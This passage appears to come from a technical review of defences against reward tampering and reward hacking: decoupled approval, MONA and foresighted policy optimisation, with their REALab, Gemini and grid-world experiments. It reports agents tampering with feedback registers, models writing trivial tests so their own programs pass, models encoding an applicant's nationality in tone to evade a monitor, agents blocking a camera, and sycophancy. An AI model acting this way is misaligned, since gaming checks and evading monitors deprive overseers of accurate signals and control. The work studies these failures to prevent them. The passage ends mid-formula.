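The last term is a product of two averages because c depends on a, and a and k are independent once the state and the policy are given. Its second factor is zero:

E[∇ log π(k | s)] = Σₖ π(k | s) ∇ log π(k | s) = Σₖ ∇π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0.

The action probabilities sum to one, so making some actions more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount. A bonus that every query shares therefore doesn't push the policy in any direction on average. In ordinary training, c depends on the same action that appears in the score function, so the average of their product doesn't split into a product of two averages, and the corruption remains.

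### A worked example

Suppose an agent can work, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0. Tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the supervisor gives on that step. The policy currently chooses each action with probability 0.5.

Ordinary training records 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it makes tampering more likely. In decoupled training, the action the developer asks about doesn't depend on whether the agent tampers. If the agent tampers on half the steps, both ratings rise by 5 on average, to 6 for working and 5 for tampering. The difference of 1 is correct, and it doesn't change with how often the agent tampers.

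Some forms of corruption that the theorem doesn't cover are also harmless here. If tampering replaced every rating with 10 instead of adding 10, the averages would be 5.5 for working and 5 for tampering. The gap between the averages would shrink as tampering became more common and disappear if the agent did nothing else, but it would never reverse.

The cancellation holds only on average. In the additive case, a query about working yields 1 on some steps and 11 on others, and the learner has to detect a difference of 1 through that noise. A larger bonus slows learning, though it doesn't bias the update.

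### A hidden correlation in Q-learning

Independent sampling was not enough when Uesato and colleagues applied it to Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value and usually picks the one with the highest estimate. In their test on a two-action problem with the same numbers as the example above, the estimate for tampering was almost always higher than the estimate for working.

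The cause was the policy's own variation during training. The action and the query are independent at each step, but both are more likely to be tampering when the policy favours it, so they become correlated over the whole of training. The estimate for tampering therefore changes mostly on steps with inflated ratings, while the estimate for working changes mostly on steps without them.

The remedy is to scale up each update in proportion to how unlikely its query was. With this correction, the algorithm chose working more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs from random starting estimates. It did so in 15 runs without the correction and in none without decoupling. The policy-gradient version did so in 95 runs. In the others, it explored too little to learn because of a bad starting point.

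### When corruption favours the tampering action

The proof fails if the bonus depends on the query. Suppose tampering adds 10 only to ratings of tampering, as it might if the agent persuaded its supervisor that tampering was a good idea. Uesato and colleagues call such actions *self-aggrandizing*. In the decoupled scheme, a query about tampering gets the bonus only if the agent also tampered on that step. If the policy tampers with probability p, ratings of tampering average 10p, while ratings of working still average 1.

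| Average recorded rating | Working | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| True rating | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary training | 1 | 10 |
| Decoupled, bonus for every query, p = 0.5 | 6 | 5 |
| Decoupled, bonus for tampering queries only, p = 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| Decoupled, bonus for tampering queries only, p = 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 |

The guarantee fails once p exceeds 0.1. Training makes tampering rarer if the policy starts below that threshold and more common if it starts above it. Either change reinforces itself, because tampering's average rating rises and falls with its frequency. A larger bonus lowers the threshold. With a bonus of 1,000, the threshold is one step in a thousand, so a policy that tampers once in 500 steps is already above it.

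Uesato and colleagues suggest that a weaker guarantee might hold as long as the policy rarely chooses self-aggrandizing actions, but they leave the proof to future work. In the example, p is the probability of *taking* the tampering action. A developer could therefore keep p low by letting a trusted policy act during training while the new policy supplies only the queries.

Keeping p low helps less if the corruption lasts. If a recommender accidentally shows Bob conspiracy content once and he becomes a conspiracy theorist, he will answer every later query about such content with +100, whatever the recommender does on those steps. The corruption's effect then depends on how many of the queries Bob answers after he has changed. A lasting change that raised all of his ratings equally would still cancel out.

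Many plausible forms of influence over people raise the ratings of particular outputs rather than all outputs. For example, a user who has come to like flattery rates flattering answers higher. Decoupled approval therefore works best against tampering with a scoring mechanism, and protects much less against changes in what a judge values.

### The REALab experiments

In 2020, Uesato, Kumar and their colleagues at DeepMind tested decoupled approval in REALab, a simulator in which feedback has to pass through physical objects. Each object, called a *register*, is a pair of blocks, and the distance between them encodes a number, such as the latest reward. The agent can push, carry or throw the blocks. Moving one block changes the next reading, while moving the other changes every reading from then on.

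In the Unlock Door task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each in a large room. Standing on a sensor unlocks a door to a large apple, which is worth 10 and ends the episode. The best plan is to collect the small apples before the large one. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the true feedback and the register's reading ever differed by more than 10. They averaged the results over two training runs and measured each trained agent over 5,000 episodes.

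| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reference agent, rewards delivered directly | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent walked straight to the registers and carried them around, ignoring the apples. Penalising the agent when a trained detector recognised tampering did not eliminate the tampering.

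The reference agent's rewards didn't pass through the blocks, so it gained nothing by moving them, yet it also disturbed them in 6% of episodes. That rate is a rough estimate of how often an agent disturbs the blocks by accident, and the decoupled policy gradient matched it. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to separate active tampering from a failure to keep the mechanism working, so they recommend comparing each agent with a baseline instead of expecting a rate of zero.

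#### What the short horizon achieved and what decoupling added

The two approval agents without decoupling optimise only the immediate rating of the action they take. They mostly gathered apples, and tampered when their route took them next to a register. In one recorded episode, the agent collected apples until it met a register, threw it to produce a high reading, and then went back to the task. The short horizon gave the agents no reason to seek out a register, but tampering with one within reach still raised the rating immediately, as the button did in the two-turn task.

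Decoupling removed much of this opportunistic tampering. The rate fell from 18% to 6% with policy gradients and from 26% to 12% with Q-learning, while repeated runs of these agents differed by less than three percentage points. The effect on returns is less clear. Returns varied by up to 1 between runs, so the policy gradient's rise from 13.4 to 13.7 could be chance, but Q-learning's 2.4-point gain is harder to attribute to chance.

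The drop from 78% to the approval agents' rates is due to better feedback as well as a shorter horizon. The standard agent learned from rewards, while the approval agents learned from the ratings of a neural network that the researchers had already trained on the same task with direct access to the true rewards. The experiment isolates the effect of decoupling much more cleanly, because each decoupled agent differs from its approval counterpart mainly in which action it requests feedback on.

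Decoupling isn't always necessary. In a second task, Seek-Avoid, the agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones, and this time the researchers trained the rating network to disapprove of tampering. The standard agent still tampered in 68% of episodes, but the approval policy gradient did so in only 1%, with or without decoupling. Its return was slightly higher without decoupling (14.4 versus 13.7).

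Uesato and colleagues also generated 1,000 small random problems, each with ten states and four actions, and corrupted the ratings by amounts larger than the rewards. They counted a run as a success if the agent earned more than 80% of what its supervisor would have earned. The decoupled policy gradient succeeded on all 1,000 problems, and the version without decoupling succeeded on 35%. These problems fit the theorem's assumptions, so the result mainly confirms the theory. REALab is a harder test because the researchers don't believe its corruption is uniform, but decoupling still reduced tampering there.

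### What the method assumes

#### Accurate approval

Decoupling removes the corruption that an action causes, but not the errors that the supervisor would have made anyway. Alignment collapse begins with those errors, so decoupling alone wouldn't prevent it.

Accurate approval is also harder to give than accurate rewards, because the supervisor has to judge an action's long-run consequences, which the learner won't consider. The rating network in REALab could do this because it had already learned to solve the task. It rated each action as if the best possible behaviour would follow. A better rating would assume the agent's actual later behaviour, but it would have to change throughout training, and Uesato and colleagues doubt that people would find such ratings natural to give.

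A supervisor who recognises tampering can give it a low rating, but decoupled approval doesn't depend on the supervisor recognising it. This is its main advantage over detection. In the Unlock Door experiment, for example, the supervisor had no information about whether an action would disturb a register.

#### Judging actions that nobody took

A supervisor who rates an action the agent took can look at its effects. A decoupled query concerns an action that may never have happened, so the supervisor has to imagine its effects. That is easy for "turn left at the door" and difficult for "reorganise the database". For a robot, Uesato and colleagues suggest rating goal locations instead of individual motor commands.

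Larger actions would make ratings easier to give but also make tampering easier. A single instruction can start a long sequence of smaller steps, one of which may change the evaluator, so the agent could tamper within a single action. Decoupling would then be more useful than a short horizon, although the supervisor would have to predict the results of a sequence that nobody had run.

Human ratings also take a lot of time to collect. The REALab agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, which was practical only because a network supplied the ratings. Uesato and colleagues point to other approval-based methods that learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, but in those methods the feedback was on the actions the agent took.

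#### Ratings that only need to be compared

The cancellation works because a policy gradient depends on how an action's rating compares with the ratings of the alternatives, and adding the same constant to every rating doesn't change that comparison. Other kinds of feedback don't have this property. Uesato and colleagues also trained agents to imitate a demonstrator whose chosen action reached them through a register as a number. Adding a constant to that number makes it stand for a different action, so when a block moved and changed the number, the agent learned to copy the wrong action. One imitation method earned about half of its usual return and another about a quarter.

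#### Generalisation beyond training

The strongest convergence result, for Q-learning, assumes the agent stores a separate value for each state-action pair. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so an update in one state can change behaviour in another. Uesato and colleagues suggest this may be why decoupled Q-learning still tampered in 12% of Unlock Door episodes, twice the reference rate.

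The proof also covers only what training rewards. A policy with no incentive to tamper during training might still tamper in a situation it has never encountered. Uesato and colleagues leave this question open and propose studying it first in function approximators simpler than neural networks.

### Language models

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to train a language model with decoupled approval. The closest work is *MONA*, in which Farquhar and colleagues combine a short horizon with far-sighted approval but rate the action the model took.

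One reason may be that developers have a simpler remedy for the most obvious kind of tampering. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes exploits of a judge's biases from exploits that alter the environment, such as rewriting the tests that grade a program. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studies the second kind by giving a language model write access to its own evaluation environment. The paper presents this as a controlled stress test, not a typical production setup, because restricting the model's permissions on the tests is generally simpler than the paper's own remedy of intervening on the model's internal representations.

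Decoupling would also be awkward to apply here. It assumes that asking about an action is harmless even when taking the action is not. But the usual way to test a program is to run it, and a program that rewrites its tests will do so whether it is run as an action or as a query. The developer could run each program in a fresh copy of the environment, but that isolation would solve the problem without decoupling. Similarly, a chat assistant's action is its answer, and a person has to read the answer to rate it, so a manipulative answer can affect its reader even as a query.

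In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) give a language-model example of an evaluator that comes to favour particular outputs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model so that, mainly when the prompt included the phrase "can you", its better answers tended to contain the word "AI" and its worse answers didn't. Another model, GPT-4.1, then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer contained the word, compared with 0.1% in which only the rejected answer did. Human raters showed nearly the same pattern.

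When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 ranked the one without the word "AI" higher 79% of the time. But the reward model trained on its rankings did not separate the word from the quality that accompanied it, and scored the answer *with* "AI" higher in 77% of similar pairs. Training the policy on this reward model raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to 100%. The researchers found weaker versions of the effect with brand promotion, political messages and statements about self-preservation, where they selected the best of several sampled answers instead of training the policy further.

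Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between the word "AI" and quality into the model, and they leave open whether ordinary training would produce one. The model also didn't gain by changing its evaluator, so this isn't tampering in the sense used here. But the example shows how a policy's outputs can produce a non-uniform error, since the reward model gives extra credit only to answers that contain the word. Asking about a second, independently sampled answer wouldn't remove that credit, because any answer containing "AI" would still receive it when the developer asked about that answer.

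Changing the answers themselves did remove the effect. When Hahm and colleagues made the two kinds of answer similar in quality, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 samples no longer increased the share of answers containing the word. When the biased answers were only slightly better, that share rose from 11% to 33%. Decoupled approval draws its queries from the policy being trained, so the judge would see the same mixture of answers.

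## Short optimisation horizons with a far-sighted overseer

Decoupled approval changes which action receives a score. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed *Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (MONA), which scores the action taken, as usual, but does not count later scores towards it. An action's score consists only of its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be for the rest of the task. The approval agents in REALab that lacked decoupling worked on much the same principle.

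MONA targets *multi-step reward hacking*. Reward hacking is any behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want, and tampering is one form of it. A hack is multi-step if it combines at least two steps that wouldn't have earned the same return separately. Like decoupled approval, MONA doesn't rely on anyone recognising such a hack.

### The objective

In state sᵢ, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action aᵢ that maximises

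E[r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …],

where the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. MONA maximises only

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. The policy can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only where the overseer sees why an action would help. The overseer must also judge the action without observing what it leads to.

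Good approval can make up for the short horizon. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if rᴬ equals the future reward that an optimal policy would collect after the action, MONA produces an optimal policy. If rᴬ equals the future reward that a weaker expert would collect, MONA does at least as well as that expert, and so at least as well as perfect imitation of the expert.

In a hypothetical example, a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which the developer scores with those tests.

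| Tests written on step one | Overseer's score for the tests | Score for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | **0.9** | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Trivial | 0.8 | 1.0 | **1.8** |

Ordinary training rewards the first step with the total from both steps. This makes trivial tests more likely, because the tests the model writes in step one evaluate its work in step two. MONA rewards the first step only with the overseer's rating of that step, 0.9 for thorough tests or 0.8 for trivial ones, so it makes thorough tests more likely. The overseer needs only a slight preference for thorough tests, and doesn't have to foresee how the model would exploit trivial ones.

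The change to the training code is small. The researchers cut each recorded episode into one-step episodes, add the approval if the reward doesn't already include it, and run an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm on the result.

### Three experiments

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings and gave both methods the same feedback on every step. Two of the settings used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash.

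#### Writing one's own tests

The first setting follows the example above. The model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, and a fixed copy of Gemini scored them for validity and correctness but not for coverage. The model then wrote a program, whose score was the fraction of the model's tests it passed, minus a penalty for length. The test score counted a tenth as much as the program score. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement.

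Hacking here meant writing correct tests that were too easy, then a program that did little more than pass them. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model responded to a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and a program that returned the list unchanged. Later in training, it tended to repeat one test and write a program that returned a constant. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training scored higher on the model's own tests, while MONA scored higher on held-out tests that the researchers trusted. Both models tried the hack during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

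Daniel Filan raised a difficulty with this result when he interviewed David Lindner, one of MONA's developers (Filan, 2025, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*). A trivial test can be correct, so a rater that checks only correctness should score it as highly as a thorough one, and MONA training would then favour neither. Lindner replied that the rater probably favoured more comprehensive tests a little, despite its instructions, and that a human overseer would too. The team hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. The experiment therefore shows that MONA removes the pressure towards trivial tests, but the rater's preference for comprehensive tests may explain why the model wrote good ones.

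#### Hiding an applicant's nationality

In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned or hinted at the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

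Reward rose well above 0.4 under ordinary training and settled close to 0.4 under MONA. The monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 for both models, on a scale of 0 to 1. To test whether nationality affected the decisions, the researchers changed it and left the rest of the application alone. The ordinarily trained model's reward fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. The ordinary model had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English, which in this data meant a rejection.

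The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model still hid the information in its tone. They suspect Gemini was already reluctant to mention nationality.

The model left its evaluator alone, so this wasn't tampering, but the benefit of its first step again came only at the second. The MONA result may also depend on how strong the training is. Filan pointed out that a summary might carry traces of nationality by accident, and that MONA still rewards the second step for detecting them. Lindner thought stronger training might indeed produce this behaviour.

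#### Blocking the camera

The third setting is the grid world mentioned earlier. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. The agent is supposed to push in one box, but it can block the camera and push in two. The approval came from a policy that delivers a single box. Blocking the camera doesn't help that policy, so blocking earned no approval.

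*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from data DeepMind released for the neural-network version. With ordinary training, the agent hacked in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it hacked in 0.0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

MONA might have succeeded only because its agent never came across the hack. To rule this out, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the behaviour in about as many steps as it had needed to learn the task from scratch.

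They also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised, from one to the full fifty. The hack returned at longer horizons, first from starting positions where it took few moves. When they added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but at some horizons it still performed well without hacking. But random noise is a mild test, because a real overseer's errors are likely to follow a pattern.

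A longer horizon doesn't always lead to a higher return. Suppose one path gives rewards of +1, −10 and +100, and another gives −1, +10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and ends with a total of 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead takes the second, because its first two rewards add up to 9 rather than −9, and ends with −91. Because of examples like this, the team couldn't prove any general rule about how the length of the horizon affects the tradeoff between safety and performance.

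Step-by-step feedback alone doesn't shorten the horizon, since the ordinarily trained models also received it and still hacked. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in transformers trained with rewards to gather information. Those rewarded for immediate progress acted most like one-step planners, while those rewarded for the final outcome acted like full planners. A third group received step-by-step rewards designed to leave the best overall plan unchanged, and also acted like full planners.

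### Where the approval comes from

An overseer could try to improve its approval by checking what an action leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task by giving each summary to a frozen copy of the model, letting the copy decide, and using the result as approval for the summary. The hack returned because the trained model learned to sway the copy through tone, even though the copy was frozen and couldn't learn to cooperate.

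The researchers rank the ways of producing approval by how much each depends on outcomes. At the safe end, overseers judge whether an action would help them finish the task themselves, which rules out any plan they couldn't carry out. At the other end, overseers let the agent finish and score the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers generally favour having overseers predict how useful an action will be if the agent continues, without watching it continue.

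Better forecasting doesn't necessarily make an overseer safer. If a prediction market supplied the approval in the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality and bid up a summary because it would lead to a high reward. The overseer would then approve the hack without knowing it existed. Filan argued that a person could make the same mistake. An overseer might correctly foresee that a new company will make money, and approve the step that founds it, without seeing that the money will come from something shady. Lindner accepted that MONA fails in such cases but expected them to be uncommon, because an overseer who doesn't understand a hack usually won't foresee the reward it leads to, and one who does will disapprove of the hack.

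Heath tested approval from a less reliable source by training simple classifiers to predict whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or to hacking. His best run showed no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. He trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original experiment, and ran most configurations only once. An agent that usually fails at the task has little chance to hack it, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

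### Hacking within a single step

MONA does not remove the incentive to deceive the overseer within a single step. For example, a chat assistant that flatters its user is rewarded in the same step. In the programming task, both methods sometimes produced programs that listed each test's expected answer, and the researchers used the length penalty to discourage this. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reports that AI agents often hard-code answers to the tests that check their work. MONA doesn't help when an agent can do this in a single edit.

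The developers reply that single-step hacks are easier to catch, because in one step a model has fewer ways to mislead its overseer and is less able to reach situations that people don't understand. That depends on what counts as a step. Farquhar and colleagues advise choosing the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately, and keeping it well below the size at which the model could do unacceptable harm. Lindner gave Filan the example of a research agent that works for an hour, rather than a day, before someone judges its approach. Nobody knows how short a safe step would be for a much more capable system, but it might be very short.

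Steven Byrnes presses this point in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, an essay on an earlier version of the idea. In that version, a model may think for hours before it proposes a step for people to audit. Training on the audit then rewards planning, inventive strategies and accurate predictions of the auditors' reactions, all of which a model with bad goals could use. Byrnes accepts that the method avoids gradually reinforcing small, unnoticed grabs for power in the real world, but he doubts that it does much about harmful goals that a model acquires in other ways. The MONA paper acknowledges that a model might pursue a multi-step hack that its training never rewarded.

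### What the overseer can't appreciate

Training with MONA doesn't teach a policy to take good steps whose value the overseer can't see. The developers' example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts at first took for a mistake. Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the example too pessimistic because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously, and people could often make sense of other surprising moves by looking about ten moves ahead. He suggested training a Go program with approval based on a strong amateur's judgment, to measure how far the program could surpass its overseer.

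Lindner expected MONA to exceed human performance in many fields, because people can recognise a good research proposal that they wouldn't have thought of. He didn't claim that it would match ordinary training with a correct reward. Byrnes is far less hopeful and calls the performance penalty "potentially infinite", meaning that a system trained this way might achieve nothing significant. He assumes that future AI will learn more like a human brain than like today's language models, and says his estimate may not apply to those models. The experiments can't settle this disagreement, because they used tasks where the specified reward was wrong, so ignoring part of it helped.

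MONA's developers didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025 because they thought people could still detect and patch reward hacking before it did serious damage. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute now describes agents that sometimes cheat even while citing instructions not to, so people are detecting the behaviour but evidently haven't fixed it.

### Within an episode and between rounds

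MONA shortens the horizon *within an episode*, so it determines which rewards from the same task count towards an action, but not what happens when a developer refits the evaluator *between rounds* of training. In the notation used earlier, MONA changes the score J(θ, φ) that the policy maximises, but doesn't specify how the evaluator φ*(θ) responds to the policy or whether the update includes the steering term. The language-model experiments don't test this, because their raters stayed frozen throughout.

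Lindner told Filan that RLHF is usually close to MONA already, because developers optimise one response at a time for approval. Iterative RLHF on single responses therefore combines a short horizon with a fixed-evaluator update. If alignment collapse occurs there, it occurs despite the protection MONA offers, because a policy can exploit a reward model's errors in a single step.

The two choices are also independent in the other direction, since a developer could train on single responses and still add a term for their effect on the evaluator's next refit. The policy would then have an incentive to influence the evaluator that scores it in the next round, but no incentive to set up a hack several steps ahead within a task.

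## The argument that ignoring the influence causes collapse

Developers refit a reward model to correct the errors that the policy exploited in the last round of training. Gauthier and colleagues argue that the policy will keep finding new errors as long as its updates treat the reward model as fixed. They derive what such updates omit, prove that a simple system fails without it, and propose a way to restore it. They first published the argument in May 2026, and their November revision added experiments on when the failure occurs.

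### The policy as leader

The argument treats iterative RLHF as a *Stackelberg game*, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. A leader who knows how the follower will respond can take that into account when choosing a move. The policy is the leader and the reward model is the follower, because the policy's outputs become the reward model's training data. After refitting, the reward model has the parameters φ*(θ) that minimise its prediction error L(θ, φ) on the outputs of policy θ. The leader's objective is then the full objective defined earlier, F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)).

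The game only approximates real training. It assumes that the developer trains the reward model nearly to convergence between policy updates, so that each policy is scored by a reward model fitted to that policy's outputs. Ordinary training also treats the evaluator as fixed when updating the policy, so it makes no use of the policy's position as leader.

### From the refit to the steering term

At the best fit, no small change to the reward model's parameters reduces its error, so ∇_φ L(θ, φ*(θ)) = 0. This must stay true as the policy changes. Differentiating with respect to θ gives

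H · dφ*/dθ + ∂(∇_φ L)/∂θ = 0,

and therefore

dφ*/dθ = −H⁻¹ · ∂(∇_φ L)/∂θ.

H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to φ. It measures how sharply the error rises as the parameters move away from the best fit. If it rises sharply, the data constrain the parameters tightly, and a change in the policy moves them only a little.

Gauthier and colleagues then express this response in terms of individual outputs. They use *influence functions*, a tool from statistics that estimates how a fitted model would change if one data point counted slightly more. Leaving out the prompt to keep the formulas short, let ℓ(y; φ) be the reward model's prediction error on output y. The influence of y is

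I(y) = −H⁻¹ ∇_φ ℓ(y; φ*).

A change in the policy makes some outputs more common in the reward model's training data and others rarer. The reward model's total response combines the influences of all these outputs:

dφ*/dθ = E[I(y) ∇ log π(y)ᵀ].

The policy gains from this response only if it raises the average score. Let g = E[∇_φ r_φ(y)], the direction in which a change to the reward model's parameters would raise that average fastest. The steering term is then

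E[⟨g, I(y)⟩ ∇ log π(y)].

The inner product ⟨g, I(y)⟩ is positive if training on more examples of y would raise the average score. The expression has the same form as an ordinary policy gradient, with ⟨g, I(y)⟩ in place of the reward. Adding the two gives a policy gradient for a single *effective reward*:

r̃(y) = r_φ*(y) + ⟨g, I(y)⟩.

An update that includes the steering term therefore maximises the current score plus a bonus or penalty for the output's effect on the next refit.

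A deliberately crude reward model shows what the steering term can contribute. Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often, one worth 2 and the other worth 8. The reward model has a single parameter, the score it gives every answer, and fitting it by squared error sets that score to the average, 5. An ordinary update therefore favors neither answer. But giving more weight to the better answer would raise the fitted score, and giving more weight to the worse one would lower it. Adding their influences, +3 and −3, to the score gives effective rewards of 8 and 2, so the steering term recovers the true values from the judgments even though the reward model is too simple to represent them.

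### Why foresight tends to help, and when it might not

For any reward model fitted by squared error, the second part of the effective reward is

−(r(y) − U(y)) · ⟨g, H⁻¹ ∇_φ r(y)⟩,

where U(y) is the true value of the output. The first factor is negative if the reward model overrates y and positive if it underrates y. If the inner product is positive, an overrated output therefore loses reward and an underrated output gains some. Gauthier and colleagues call an optimal policy "naturally self-correcting" for this reason. Under their assumptions, the inner product is positive on average over the policy's outputs, but it can be negative for a particular output. The effective reward can then favour an overrated output, because correcting its score would happen to raise the scores of other outputs.

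The steering term can also reward a policy for influencing its raters, as in the earlier example of raters who acquire a taste for length. The paper itself describes sycophancy, the behaviour that proponents of the first position want to prevent, as an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer the reward model towards overestimates. The derivation assumes that the judgments are accurate, and foresight is much less attractive if the policy can corrupt them.

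Foresight should help when judgments are accurate. Suppose the developer fits the reward model by squared error with no other restraint, and the reward model can shift all its scores by a constant. Its average score over the policy's outputs must then equal their average true value, because otherwise a constant shift would reduce the error. The full objective F therefore equals the average true value minus the penalty for straying, so a policy that maximises F does what the developer wants, even if the reward model misjudges individual outputs.

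This equality does not hold exactly in ordinary RLHF, where raters compare pairs of outputs and so determine only the differences between scores. Gauthier and colleagues extend their formula for the effective reward to comparisons, but they warn that when the reward model can't represent people's preferences, increasing the objective may not increase the true value. They expect a foresighted policy to do better because it stays where the reward model's estimates are more reliable.

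### How the loop goes wrong

The score of any output is its true value plus an error. An ordinary policy update raises the average score, and raising the error is often easier than improving the output.

Suppose a reward model gives answers too much credit for citing sources. The policy adds citations, including irrelevant ones, and raters mark those answers down. The next refit reduces the credit for citations. But the data now consist mostly of heavily cited answers, so the reward model has little evidence about other kinds, and the refit may also have raised the scores of answers that nobody has judged. If the reward model now overrates answers that sound confident, the policy moves towards those. The cycle then repeats, with each refit correcting an error only after the policy has exploited it.

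Gauthier and colleagues define alignment collapse as the failure of this process to reach the leader's best solution. They claim that retraining reinforces the exploited errors. This needs explaining if the judgments are accurate, because an accurate judgment of an overrated output should lower its score. The paper's simplest example shows how a refit can make a score more accurate and still push the policy in the wrong direction.

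### A calculation with a linear reward model

In this example, an output is a point in space, and its true value follows a bell curve centered on a target. The reward model is linear, a weighted sum of the coordinates, so its scores can rise in some direction but can't form a peak. The policy receives a penalty that grows with the square of its distance from the origin.

The numbers below are a calculation from Gauthier and colleagues' formulas. The maximum value is 10, the bell curve's sharpness is 0.3, the penalty coefficient is 0.2, and the reward model has no weight decay. Its initial weights point straight at the target, which is 3.46 units from the origin. The policy then stays on the line through the origin and the target, and only its distance r along that line matters:

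- The true value is U(r) = 10 · exp(−0.3(r − 3.46)²).
- The reward model's score is w · r, where w is its slope.
- The penalty is 0.1r².

For a fixed slope w, the policy does best at r = w/0.2. The reward model then receives the true value of that output and adjusts its slope slightly to reduce its error. The table shows the results at three distances.

| Policy's distance from the origin | Reward model's slope | Its score for the output | True value | Effect of the next refit |
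|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 5.26 | Steeper slope |
| 3.46 (the target) | 0.69 | 2.40 | 10.00 | Steeper slope |
| 4.99 | 1.00 | 4.98 | 4.98 | None |

If the policy starts closer to the origin than the target is, it passes through the target. The output there is worth 10 but scores only 2.4. A linear reward model can raise that score only by becoming steeper, and a steeper slope moves the policy farther out. The process stops when the score equals the true value, at a distance of about 4.99, where the output is worth about 5.0.

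At that point, the reward model scores the output correctly, but its score rises by about 1.0 for each further unit of distance while the true value falls by about 4.6. More judgments of the same output won't reveal this, because they match the reward model's score. The reward model underrates the policy's output at every step along the way, and retraining to correct that error pushes the policy past the target, so the policy isn't exploiting an overrated output.

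A policy that anticipates a full refit would instead maximise U(r) − 0.1r², because the score of its output will equal the true value after the refit. It would stop at a distance of about 3.35, slightly short of the target because of the penalty, with a true value of about 9.96. It would also do better by the learner's own measure, with a score after the penalty of 8.8 instead of 2.5.

The steering term accounts for the difference. At a distance of 4.99, the direct part of the gradient is zero, so an ordinary update leaves the policy where it is. The steering term there is about −5.6, so a foresighted update would move the policy back towards the target.

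Gauthier and colleagues prove that, in general, the policy always settles beyond the best point on the line if the learning rate is small enough and the reward model still underrates the policy's output at that point. They also prove that the policy never leaves the line set by the initial weights, because the reward model learns only from outputs on that line. If the initial weights pointed 30 degrees away from the target, the best point on the line would be worth 4.1, and ordinary training would end at 3.1.

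This calculation gives the foresighted policy information about how people would judge outputs slightly different from its own, which it needs to anticipate the refit. A real policy would lack this information, so someone would have to supply it or the method would have to estimate it.

### Foresighted policy optimisation

The proposed remedy, *foresighted policy optimisation* (FPO), adds the second part of the effective reward to the score that the policy maximises. A coefficient λ sets its strength:

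score for training = r_φ(y) + λ · (correction for y).

The exact correction is ⟨g, I(y)⟩. It requires the inverse of the Hessian, which is impractical to compute for a reward model with millions of parameters. It also requires the true value of the output or the true preference for it, because the influence depends on how wrong the reward model is.

The *relaxed* form makes three approximations. It replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, as if every parameter responded equally to training. It considers only how training on an output would change that output's own score, ignoring the effect on other scores. And it uses the reward model's present parameters instead of waiting for the refit. For squared error, the correction becomes

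−(r_φ(y) − U(y)) · ‖∇_φ r_φ(y)‖².

This lowers the training score of an overrated output and raises that of an underrated one. The size of the adjustment depends on how easily training can change the reward model's score. Unlike the exact form, it doesn't let an overrated output gain from its effect on others, but it still requires the true value.

That requirement makes the relaxed form's results hard to interpret. Write k for ‖∇_φ r_φ(y)‖². The score used in training is then

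(1 − λk) · r_φ(y) + λk · U(y),

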